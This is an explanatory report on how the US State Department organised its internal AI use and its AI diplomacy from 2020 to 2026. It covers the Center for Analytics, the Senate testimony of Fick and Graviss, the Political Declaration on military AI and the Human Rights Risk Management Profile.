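# The State Department's Center for Analytics and its AI diplomacy offices

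## Two kinds of AI work at the State Department, 2020 to 2023

The United States Department of State works on artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Its employees use AI, for example to sort diplomatic cables or study voting at the United Nations. Its diplomats also negotiate about AI, as they do about trade or nuclear weapons, and try to persuade other governments and foreign companies to accept rules for it.

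Between 2020 and 2023, the State Department assigned its internal AI work and its AI diplomacy to different offices. The Center for Analytics, on the management side, supplied data and AI to the department's own staff. The new Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (the cyber bureau) and the smaller Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (the technology envoy's office) were mainly responsible for the diplomacy. The arms control bureau dealt with military AI.

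The first kind of work could also take place abroad, even during a negotiation. In 2022 the United States sent a data scientist with its delegation to COP27, that year's UN climate conference, to model the effects of other countries' proposals during the talks. This was work of the first kind because the subject was the climate and the data analysis was only a tool.

### The three offices

The Center for Analytics came first and began as a data office. It opened on January 16, 2020, to bring data tools and training to about 75,000 employees at 200 posts, according to FedScoop's *State Department calls new Center for Analytics a ‘strategic milestone’*. Janice deGarmo, the acting chief data officer, led it. Its early projects included forecasting security trends in 5G wireless networks. The goals in the State Department's *Data Informed Diplomacy* (2020) suggest that the department was still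 finding out what data it had. They were to train a group of analysts, write a first data strategy and catalog the department's data, all by September 2021.

The Center was one of three directorates in the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions, an arm of the Under Secretary for Management. The department called that office its "internal management consultant" on the web page *Office of Management Strategy and Solutions*. The State Department's *Biden Administration May 2024 Org Chart* (2024) shows the office alongside those for budgets, personnel, diplomatic security and medical services. Matthew Graviss, a systems engineer who had held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, became chief data officer in December 2020 and took charge of the Center. By the fall of 2023 he was also the department's first chief AI officer, with the title Chief Data and AI Officer.

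The cyber bureau followed in April 2022, as part of Secretary of State Antony Blinken's plan to modernize the department. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that the bureau merged three existing teams. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, said the purpose was to bring scattered cyber work and its leadership into a single unit. Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer who had built and run a cybersecurity software company, became the bureau's first ambassador-at-large that September.

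Congress wrote the bureau into law in December 2022. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the bureau's head to be confirmed by the Senate and to report to the Deputy Secretary of State, the department's second-ranking official. The secretary may instead place the head under a lower-ranking under secretary, but only after consulting two congressional committees and sending them a written justification at least 15 days ahead. Graviss ranked lower, running a directorate inside an office that reported to an under secretary.

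Congress also listed twenty principal duties for the bureau's head, ranging from data privacy to radio spectrum, but AI was not among them. The bureau had to base its AI work on broader duties, such as advising the secretary on "cyberspace and digital issues" and taking on whatever else the secretary assigned.

The technology envoy's office had the weakest legal basis of the three. Blinken proposed it in October 2021 and set it up on his own initiative. It opened on January 3, 2023, to coordinate diplomacy on AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum information. The State Department's opening announcement, *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), named a deputy envoy, Seth Center, to build up the office, but no envoy. The Congressional Record (2024) for July 30 contains a Senate proposal to require such an office by law, under a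 Senate-confirmed envoy.

Under Blinken's first plan, the cyber bureau's head and the technology envoy would both report to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman for a year, The Hill reported. When the envoy's office opened, it instead reported to Sherman through Fick, according to OODA Loop's *The State Department Launches the Office of the Special Envoy* (2023). Fick therefore oversaw both offices and represented both when he spoke about AI diplomacy in 2023.

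### Fick and Graviss before the Senate

On November 15, 2023, Fick and Graviss testified together before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which oversees the department. The committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024) contains the transcript and written answers that the two men sent in later.

Fick and Graviss described the same division of labor. In his *Statement for the Record* (2023), Fick called it "an important distinction" that his team was "leading U.S. diplomacy on technology topics with external, international audiences". At the hearing, he added that Graviss's work was "focused on AI deployment within the Department". In his *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer* (2023), Graviss wrote that his team "promotes AI internally at the Department", while Fick's work was "largely externally facing". When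 Senator James Risch of Idaho, the committee's senior Republican, asked Graviss what the world's "AI police" might look like, he replied that he could speak only about what the department was doing internally.

Both men also linked the department's internal AI work to its diplomacy. Fick wrote that diplomacy on AI is "stronger when we lead by example", and Graviss used the same phrase. Neither set out the full argument, but it is easy to reconstruct. In 2023 the United States was asking others to accept AI rules that nobody could enforce. Their willingness to accept such rules depends partly on whether they think the Americans take them seriously, and a department that tests its own AI systems and restricts their use can point to its own conduct. Fick came closest to making this argument when he told senators that foreign policy "will rarely be any stronger than our domestic policy", and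 that the country had to get its own house in order if it wanted legitimacy and moral authority abroad.

There was decent evidence at the hearing for a broad version of this claim. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies, and that fall the G7 group of large industrial democracies issued a code of conduct that drew heavily on them. Fick also conceded in writing that the lack of a comprehensive US data protection law "remains a key challenge" when American diplomats ask other countries for commitments on data.

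But these examples concern national policy. The witnesses gave much less support for the narrower claim that the State Department's own use of AI strengthens its position in negotiations. Graviss listed steps his side had taken: a first AI policy, an official responsible for the safe use of AI, a steering committee and, the week before, the department's first AI strategy. Neither witness named a government or company that had changed its position because of any of these steps.

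The evidence that the two offices learned from each other is weaker still. It is a single sentence in Graviss's written testimony, where he wrote that his office and Fick's "work so closely together to share what we are learning" and exchange information on AI developments at home and abroad. He left the sentence out of his spoken remarks. Fick praised the Center's work but described no exchange. Neither man mentioned a regular meeting, a shared employee, a joint project or a lesson that had passed from one office to the other, and no senator asked. The claim may well be true, since offices in the same department do talk to each other and both men had an obvious interest in doing so.

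In written questions after the hearing, Senator Benjamin Cardin of Maryland, the Democratic chairman, asked Graviss how his office coordinated with the Global Engagement Center, the department's unit for countering foreign disinformation. Graviss replied that the unit belonged to the data and AI council he chaired and had shared its findings at council meetings. He did not mention any such channel to the cyber bureau.

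Cardin also asked both men about ways to show where digital content comes from, such as watermarks and labels, a subject that both their jobs covered. Fick described plans to promote authentication standards abroad and train G7 partners and journalists to use them. Graviss described plans to label the department's own public content, and neither man mentioned the other's office.

The most concrete link between the two kinds of work came up when Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked about American influence in the international bodies that set technical standards, including those for AI. Graviss replied that the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which handles relations with the UN, had its own chief data officer under a program that he led. She used analytics on elections in those organizations to help get Americans onto the right committees. The department was thus using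 an internal data tool in negotiations about technology, though in a bureau other than Fick's.

The US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, had recently stopped backing rules on the free flow of data in talks at the World Trade Organization. Van Hollen thought this damaged the country's credibility on the issues the two witnesses worked on, and he also asked whether anyone had consulted Fick. Fick replied, "I read about the decision in the press, Senator."

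### The external work in 2023

Most of the hearing dealt with Fick's side of the work, and he presented the G7 code as its main result so far. The voluntary code, which came out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, has 11 principles for organizations that develop advanced AI systems. In a written answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Fick called it "the most substantive international effort yet" on governing AI and said that several leading American companies had voiced support. He expected any enforceable rules to come from domestic law, which could then inform international talks.

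Two weeks before the hearing, Fick had attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where a much wider group of countries, including China, agreed on a declaration about AI safety. Cardin asked whether China should have been there, given its use of facial recognition against Uyghurs and Tibetans. Fick answered that the British hosts had chosen the guests. He also saw an advantage in China's endorsement of a text that explicitly mentions human rights and transparency, though he claimed only that it helped to align international norms with American interests.

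Senator Todd Young of Indiana asked where this was heading. Fick listed four initiatives that had come together within days: the G7 code, the Bletchley declaration, President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's draft AI Act. He said the next step was to make them converge. He rejected a new group of "techno democracies" with its own secretariat and meetings, preferring to add AI to the work of existing organizations. Young observed that the department had not yet decided on a format or on who would take part, and Fick did not dispute it.

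Working toward convergence also involved arguing with allies. Fick told Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska that the European draft, which predated ChatGPT, was already out of date and would deter people from building AI companies in Europe. He had made the same argument to the German digital minister and, the week before the hearing, to President Emmanuel Macron of France.

Through a program named AI Connect, the department helped low- and middle-income countries take part in international discussions of AI and apply the technology to public problems. The funding was small, and some of it was only planned. In his prepared statement, Fick spoke of "our commitment of $15 million" to use AI for the UN's development goals, and said that private investors had since put in far more. In a later written answer, he said more cautiously that Blinken had announced that the department would work with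 Congress to provide the $15 million. The department also expected to spend at least $7.5 million over five years, or about $1.5 million a year, on the responsible use and governance of AI worldwide, including through AI Connect. Fick did not say whether this was part of the $15 million. He said that his side needed more staff, and he asked for a dedicated foreign assistance fund for cyber and digital technology.

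### Would adversaries follow the example?

Senators from both parties repeatedly questioned whether China would follow voluntary standards. Cardin said such standards work "up to a point", but that China would not be so obliging, and he wanted to hear about incentives and penalties. Risch asked more bluntly whether anyone present thought "that China or Russia are going to voluntarily comply" with norms that went against their interests. He said Russia could not obey the simplest UN rule, to leave its neighbors alone. He expected AI to develop as the internet had, with governments meddling in each other's elections despite early hopes of good behavior.

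Fick first clarified that the commitments he had described were voluntary for companies. The government had chosen them as a first step because they were quick to agree on and did not slow innovation. To deal with adversaries, he said the United States should out-innovate them and use export controls to keep them from getting the most advanced semiconductors. His third approach was to establish norms. He did not expect adversaries to obey them, but he thought a broad coalition behind a norm would leave violators visibly outside it and give Washington the standing to call them out.

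Fick answered candidly that controlling access to software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible", and pointed out that even North Korea, poor and under heavy sanctions, had built nuclear weapons. By his account, then, leading by example does not restrain anyone determined to ignore it. It can help hold a coalition together, so the case for it is best read as a claim about allies and undecided countries. Risch put the same question to Graviss, who described the department's internal rules and its team for testing AI systems. This was a fair description of his job, but it did not address Risch's worry about what other governments do "in a laboratory with the door closed".

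Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey pressed Fick on nuclear weapons. Biden was meeting President Xi Jinping of China that day, and the press had reported a possible pledge to limit AI in nuclear weapons systems. Menendez asked how anyone would enforce such a pledge. Fick cited the Political Declaration, a nonbinding American-led statement on military AI, and said that lethal systems needed a human in the loop. He agreed that Menendez's question was "exactly the right one", but said it was for colleagues elsewhere in the department to answer.

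Five weeks after the hearing, on December 22, 2023, Congress wrote the AI half of Graviss's job into law. The provision, also in the U.S. Code, requires the department to have a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, who may also serve as chief data officer. The officer oversees the department's adoption of AI and advises the secretary on its ethical use in "data-informed diplomacy". Congress told the department's chief information officer, who runs its computer systems, to consult the AI officer on spreading AI tools. It did not require similar consultation between the AI officer and the cyber bureau or the technology envoy's office.

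## How the Center for Analytics ran AI inside the department, 2023 to early 2025

The Chief AI Officer's power to make an unwilling bureau comply came mostly from the department's own rulebook and a White House memo of March 2024. The U.S. Code provision that created the position did not specify how he could do this.

In 2023 the department added its first AI policy, 20 FAM 201, to the Foreign Affairs Manual, which binds all of the department's staff. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024) described two controls that gave the Center power over other offices. The Center and the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, which runs the department's computer systems, both had to approve any AI product before an office could use it. A bureau or embassy that wanted an AI tool also had to try the department's shared tools before buying a new one.

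The Center also spread its influence by placing people in other bureaus and doing work for them. By September 2024, 15 bureaus had a chief data officer under the program Graviss led. In 2023 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his office had received more than 350 project requests in three years and had worked with over 48 bureaus and offices. The Center later led the development of StateChat, the chatbot the department deployed in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026).

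The department set out its plans in the Enterprise AI Strategy for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (the 2023 AI strategy). OODA Loop reported that Blinken signed it and the department released it on November 9, 2023, though Graviss's compliance plan gives the date as October. GovCDOIQ's *Department of State Enterprise AI Strategy* lists its four goals: secure infrastructure, a culture that embraces AI, responsible use and innovation. The first meant shared computing and faster purchasing, the second training and hiring, the third rules and better data, and the fourth small experiments that the department would expand if they worked. The full objectives, which the contracting news site OrangeSlices AI reprinted, contain almost no numbers.

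A separate performance goal for the same two years contained the numerical targets. By September 30, 2025, the State Department was to double its in-person data training hours and its number of data experts in the United States, set up a dozen data programs at embassies, and save work through AI pilots. Graviss led that effort too, so he was responsible for both spreading AI through the department and stopping uses that broke the rules.

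### The boards and committees

The White House memo came from Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president. Her memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required every large agency to have a board of senior officials to govern its use of AI. The deputy secretary had to chair the board, with the chief AI officer as vice chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. Agencies could use an existing board.

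The State Department used its Enterprise Governance Board for AI matters. The board had nine voting members: the two deputy secretaries, the under secretaries and a representative of the secretary. The Deputy Secretary for Management and Resources chaired it. Graviss served as vice chair when the board met on AI, but the compliance plan lists him under advisors and observers, not voting members.

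The Enterprise Data and AI Council, which Graviss chaired, sat below the board. Its members were deputy assistant secretaries from across the department and the officials responsible for statistics and program evaluation. The council set AI policy and standards for the whole department and had to make sure the 2023 AI strategy was carried out. It also ran campaigns on particular subjects, including one on AI in public diplomacy.

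The AI Steering Committee, which reported to Graviss and his council, dealt with more practical questions, such as the risks of a particular use or the wording of new guidance. Its co-chairs were the Responsible AI Official, who worked for Graviss, and the department's chief information security officer.

Graviss gave conflicting accounts of when this committee began. In November 2023, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the department had already launched it. Ten months later, he wrote that the department had established it in 2024. In 2023 he had also described the Responsible AI Official as its only chair, so the department may have reorganized the committee in 2024 and counted from then. Neither document explains the difference.

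The fourth and lowest level of governance consisted of rules rather than a committee. These rules, in 20 FAM 201, applied to the employees responsible for each AI use, whom the department called use case owners.

### Did the AI diplomacy offices have a seat?

An appendix to the compliance plan names 18 bureaus and offices as voting members of the steering committee. They include the bureaus for human rights, international organizations, economic affairs, nonproliferation and political-military affairs, but not the cyber bureau or the arms control bureau.

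The appendix is unclear about the technology envoy's office. Its last entry is the "Office of the Science and Technology Advisor to the Secretary", abbreviated S/TECH. That name belongs to a different office, but Fick used S/TECH for the technology envoy's office in his testimony. Either the name or the abbreviation is probably a mistake, and the appendix doesn't show which.

There is no list of the council's members. Graviss told Cardin in 2023 that the Global Engagement Center was an active member. A deputy from the cyber bureau could also have been a member. The cyber bureau was represented at least indirectly on the governance board, because its head reported by law to the Deputy Secretary of State, who had a vote.

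So the bureau that led American diplomacy on AI had no listed seat on the steering committee that handled the practical side of the department's own AI. The two sides may still have talked, but the committee is not evidence of the close exchange that Graviss had described to the Senate.

### How a bureau would get a rights-impacting tool approved

OMB reserved its strictest rules for AI that could endanger safety or affect people's rights. Young defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis for a decision or action" about a particular person or organization. That decision or action must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to essential government services.

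For example, suppose a bureau wants software that scores job applicants and passes only the highest scorers on for interviews. OMB presumed that a broad range of employment uses were rights-impacting, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *White House Finalizes AI Risk Management Standards for Federal Agencies* (2024), and this software would almost certainly qualify.

The bureau would first check whether one of the department's shared tools could do the job. If not, it would need the usual product approval from the Center and the technology bureau, as well as Graviss's approval for this particular use. Graviss could decide that the software was not rights-impacting, but only after a written risk assessment, and he had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The 2023 AI strategy had planned for the Responsible AI Official to define rights-impacting uses under Graviss's direction. From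 March 2024, OMB supplied the definition, and Graviss had to decide on exceptions himself.

Before using the software, the bureau would have to write an impact assessment explaining what the software was for, how the bureau would measure its benefit, who might be harmed and whether the data behind it was good enough. The bureau would then test the software under realistic conditions, and someone who had not helped develop it would review the results. The bureau was not supposed to use the software unless its benefits clearly outweighed its risks.

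Because the software affects rights, the bureau would also have to check whether it worked less well for some groups, such as older applicants or women. The bureau would have to correct any unlawful discrimination or stop using the scores, and it would have to consult the people affected.

Once the software was in use, the bureau would also have to monitor it, train the staff who relied on it and review its risks at least once a year. It would have to tell rejected applicants that AI had played a part in the decision. Where practicable, applicants could appeal to a person or ask for a person to judge their application instead.

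Graviss could waive a safeguard for a particular use only if he found in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. He reported that the department had not written its own criteria for waivers.

Each year, the employee responsible for the software would use the department's inventory of AI uses, which the Center managed, to certify that the software still met the requirements. If Graviss or the steering committee found that it did not comply, the employee would have to shut it down. To restart it, the bureau would need a plan for fixing the problem, approved by the Center.

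This process was strict on paper, and its most important part was the power to shut a tool down. But it relied heavily on bureaus to report on themselves, and Graviss's own organization did much of the checking. The Responsible AI Official, whose team tested AI systems, reported to him. When the Center had helped build a tool, the tool's evaluators and developers could therefore both work for Graviss. OMB's rules allowed this as long as the evaluators had not been directly involved in developing the tool. The security officer who co-chaired the steering committee was a more independent check because they came from another bureau.

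Much of the process was also not yet in place. On September 23, 2024, Graviss wrote that use case owners "will be required" to seek his approval, and that the department was still developing its guidance on rights-impacting AI. Under OMB's memo, agencies had until December 1, less than ten weeks later, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the tools, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

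### The rules for diplomats who use AI

The Center's rules applied to staff in the AI diplomacy offices when they used AI. If an officer in the cyber bureau used a public chatbot to draft talking points for a G7 meeting, the department's January 2024 guidance on such tools applied. It covered permitted uses, information security and record keeping. Department policy also required a human to check all generative AI output, regardless of audience.

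The Center did not control what the officer then said to the other G7 governments. OMB's memo covered AI that agencies developed, used or bought, so Fick's staff had to follow Graviss's rules when they used it. But the compliance plan gave Graviss no say over the department's negotiating positions.

OMB's memo had exceptions even for internal use. It did not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes many military and intelligence systems. Its safeguards for rights-impacting AI also did not apply to intelligence agencies, and the department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research belongs to the intelligence community.

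### Internal tools for foreign policy

The State Department used some of its AI for budgeting and technical support. Its public inventory (2025) includes a help-desk chatbot, software for forecasting costs and a program that finds Congress's spending instructions in the annual appropriations bill.

But Graviss told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that most of the Center's projects directly supported foreign policy objectives. The AI was therefore "internal" in the sense that the department used it, but the work could concern a war or a treaty. The Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, for instance, used computer vision on commercial satellite images to document war crimes in Ukraine.

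The American delegation to COP27 included a data scientist, whose quick modeling during the talks gave the negotiators a basis for challenging weak proposals and pressing for stronger ones. The department's climate data scientists also cut the time to produce briefing materials on 190 countries from nine hours to nine seconds, according to Graviss.

Graviss said the modeling had improved the American negotiating position, but he did not name any commitment that a country had changed because of it. He also did not say whether the model used machine learning or more ordinary statistics. The nine-second figure measures only speed, so it does not show whether the briefings were any good.

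The Bureau of International Organization Affairs studied how countries voted at the UN and used the results to decide which resolutions and elections to concentrate on and how to approach them. Graviss called this a use of AI in his spoken testimony, but in his written statement he said only that the bureau "analyzes votes". This difference is a reason for caution about how much AI was involved in the successes the Center lists.

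The declassification project had the best figures. The law requires the department to review old classified cables by a deadline, after which any unreviewed cable is automatically declassified. For decades employees had reviewed every cable by hand, which took thousands of hours and cost millions of dollars. The Center and the Bureau of Administration built a machine learning model to sort the cables into those to declassify, those to keep classified and those a person should review.

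In the department's tests, the model was over 97 percent accurate and over 60 percent faster than manual review alone, even counting the time for human oversight. In June 2024, the State Department's *State AI Pilot Results* reported that the system had cut the volume of records that humans had to review by 80 percent.

These figures all come from the department, and the accuracy rate is hard to interpret. Keeping a harmless cable secret delays its release, but releasing a sensitive one could expose a source or damage relations with another government. Graviss gave a single rate covering both errors and did not say what the testers had used as the correct answer. The department planned to publish more of the declassified cables each month, which would let outsiders look for any that should have stayed secret, but they would have no similar way to check the cables that stayed classified.

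## The military AI declaration and the human rights profile, 2023 to 2026

The Center for Analytics wrote rules for the department's own staff, and the AI diplomacy offices wrote guidance for people outside the department. Their two main documents were not binding. The arms control bureau led work on the Political Declaration of 2023, which covers armed forces. The cyber bureau published the Human Rights Profile of 2024, which is for anyone who builds or uses AI.

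### Who wrote the Political Declaration

Bonnie Jenkins, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, announced the Declaration in The Hague on February 16, 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea had started. She invited "all states" to join the United States in putting its norms into practice, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that the text came from the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The bureau later became the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability, and Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart led it under both names.

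The Pentagon also had a large part in shaping the Declaration. The measure on bias, for instance, came from ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted for its own AI in 2020. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) credited staff at the State Department and the Pentagon, along with allies and partners. Shawn Steene was a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who had helped develop the Declaration.

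There is no sign that the cyber bureau or the technology envoy's office, which had opened only six weeks before the announcement, helped write the military AI declaration. Either office may have commented on drafts, but the published accounts mention only arms control officials and the Pentagon. That is consistent with Fick's answer to the Senate in November 2023, when he left a question about AI and nuclear weapons to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

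### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February text contained 12 practices, and no other country publicly signed it. American diplomats then negotiated a revised version with other governments, and the result came out in November 2023 with 10 measures.

The number of practices changed because the negotiators dropped one on nuclear weapons and moved another, a promise of further talks, into a separate list of commitments. The November text, reprinted in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), still commits the endorsing states to "pursue continued discussions", although Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, wrote that the new version had abandoned that promise altogether. The negotiators did remove a sentence saying that these talks should cover exports of military AI.

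The wording of several other practices changed. The table compares the November text with the February text, as reprinted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No mention |
| Care by military staff | "Appropriate care", including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
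| Stopping a faulty system | States design AI so that it can disengage or shut down | States adopt "appropriate safeguards", with shutdown as one example |
| Records of how developers built a system | Auditable | Auditable by defense staff and transparent to them |
| Training | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, plus protection against automation bias |
| Exports | States discuss how the practices apply to exports | No mention |

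Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking it through. Depp welcomed its addition and considered every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or very minor. That seems too generous, because in February states were supposed to build a way of stopping a faulty system into their military AI, and by November this was only an example of a safeguard they might choose. The looser wording can be reasonably defended, since Steene and Jenks explain that safeguards should match the harm a failure could do, and a payroll program needs fewer than a missile. But it lets each government decide which systems need a way to be stopped.

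The nuclear clause was the largest loss. Depp explained that many of the countries whose support Washington wanted were reluctant to endorse limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would make the weapons seem legitimate. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) gives the same reason, but cites Depp's article for it.

American policy already required human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and dropping the clause did not change that. The arms control bureau pursued the commitment separately. Paul Dean, one of its officials, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had all publicly made that commitment and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to Fox News. Depp thought the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, were a better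 group for such an agreement.

### What the endorsing states agreed to

Governments that endorsed the November text agreed that their armed forces should use AI in line with international law, and that legal reviews are one way to check this. Under the text, senior officials should oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. Each system should have a well-defined purpose, and the armed forces should test it for that purpose throughout its life.

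These measures apply to much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks included payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis in "military AI capabilities". They explained that states agreed to minimize only "unintended" bias because a military might deliberately build a preference into a promotion tool, for example to advance officers with language skills. They also said a state had to make its development records transparent only to its own defense staff, not to other governments or the public.

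The endorsing states promised to make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out. Each government could decide what was appropriate, and the Declaration set up no inspections.

### Endorsements and the 2024 plenary

The new version attracted support quickly. It had 31 signatories when Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on November 1, 2023, according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, though Steene and Jenks counted 32. Less than two weeks later, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined the United States. The total reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 by the end of that year. More than half of the early endorsers were European, but Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic also signed.

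The State Department held the first plenary meeting on March 19 and 20, 2024, near Washington. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. Fourteen of those countries were observers that had not endorsed the Declaration, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

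The endorsing states set up three working groups to turn the principles into practice:

- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, covered training, documentation and the care that military staff should take.
- **Oversight**, led by Austria, covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

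Austria was a surprising choice because it was also one of the main supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its government evidently thought it could work on voluntary measures without giving up on the treaty.

The plenary also provides the best example of American diplomats using their government's own AI practices to persuade others. Matthew Kuan Johnson, a Pentagon official, walked delegates through an online toolkit his department had built to help its staff use AI responsibly. Stewart called the presentation "amazing", and Johnson said afterward that allied countries had been very positive. This resembled the "lead by example" argument Fick and Graviss had made to the Senate, except that the example came from the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's account does not mention the Center for Analytics.

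### Was a voluntary declaration worth having?

Critics had objected from the first day that nobody could enforce the Declaration. Michael Klare, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), said that any state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and then "violate them with impunity". The legal summary *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, as calling the Declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" the effort to get such a treaty. The United States did oppose a binding treaty, so the suspicion had some basis.

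China and Russia, the other two leading developers of autonomous weapons, also stayed out. Depp supported the Declaration but wrote that if Washington talked only to governments that already agreed, it was "simply writing down an existing norm". He wanted diplomats to concentrate on undecided countries in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

The first argument for the Declaration is that progress toward a treaty was slow. Government experts had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a UN weapons convention that works by consensus, and by the end of 2024 they had not agreed on a definition. The Declaration went from a draft that no other government had signed to a text with dozens of endorsers in nine months. It also covered targeting software and other tools outside the Geneva talks.

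Its supporters also expected practical benefits. Stewart valued a setting where governments could discuss their difficulties privately, without campaigners present. Depp pointed out that allies need some agreement on military AI to fight together, because a country may refuse to work alongside autonomous systems it considers unsafe.

These arguments make a reasonable case for the Declaration as a way for friendly militaries to learn from each other. But Klare's criticism remains unanswered, and the Declaration offers little protection against China or Russia. There is also little evidence of results. Breaking Defense, like Palayer and Bruun, describes meetings and plans, but neither source names a military that changed a system or procedure because of the Declaration.

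### The American reversal, 2025 and 2026

The endorsing states had planned to meet again in 2025. The process, which included the working groups, stopped when the Trump administration took office that year, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before the February 2026 summit. The UN secretary-general still listed the Declaration among current initiatives in June 2025, but it had no active program without American organizers. The latest available count of endorsers is still 58, from the end of 2024.

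American votes at the UN changed as well. In 2024 the United States supported a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. In December 2025 it voted against a second resolution, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, but the General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records a similar switch on autonomous weapons, where the United States supported the 2024 resolution but was one of six countries to oppose the 2025 version.

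American diplomats objected that the military AI resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. The resolution did far less than that, and its main decision was to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what might come next, since Just Security also wrote that the talks could lead to a formal UN working group.

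The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered at the UN that October, called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". It also claimed that the country continued to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". The administration thus still presented the United States as an example to others, but it had stopped asking them to sign up to common principles.

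The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits and China had endorsed the first, but neither endorsed this one (RSIS, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, 2026). About a third of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 countries, including close US allies such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

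In late 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The A Coruña document did not include a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### The Human Rights Profile

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the State Department to work with other agencies and outside groups to develop guidance on managing AI's risks to human rights. The department's cyber bureau published the guidance on July 25, 2024, as the *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

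The bureau wrote the profile for governments, companies and civil society groups around the world. It hoped to help both engineers and human rights specialists, who often misunderstand each other. Engineers may know how to manage technical risks but not what human rights law requires, and the reverse may be true of the specialists.

To connect the two, the bureau used the NIST framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The framework has four functions. "Govern" means setting up policies and responsibilities, and "map" means understanding where a system will operate and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and responding when something goes wrong. The bureau attached human rights advice to each function. It argued that human rights were a good common standard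 because they apply everywhere and already come with duties for governments and responsibilities for companies.

One of the risks the bureau listed was AI that fails to translate asylum documents properly. A bad translation could cost a refugee protection. The bureau did not work this case through, but its advice would apply to an immigration agency roughly as follows:

1. **Govern:** The agency would publish a policy on human rights in its use of AI, train its staff and decide in advance how to retire a harmful system.
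2. **Map:** It would consult asylum seekers and the groups that help them. It would also ask whether human translators could do the job with less risk.
3. **Measure:** It would choose signs of harm to track, such as the error rate for each language, and involve assessors who had not built the system.
4. **Manage:** It would deal with the most serious and likely harms first, tell the public about errors and give applicants somewhere to complain.

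Much of this sensible advice would be familiar to anyone who had used the NIST framework. The bureau added the questions of whose rights a failure could violate and what remedy those people would have.

### Too weak, or too worried about risk?

A month after the profile was published, Wells (2024) praised the idea in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile* but called guidelines without enforcement "mere rhetoric". He wanted monitoring, incentives or penalties for companies, and enforcement bodies that could hold all parties accountable. He also asked for more detail on finding and correcting bias.

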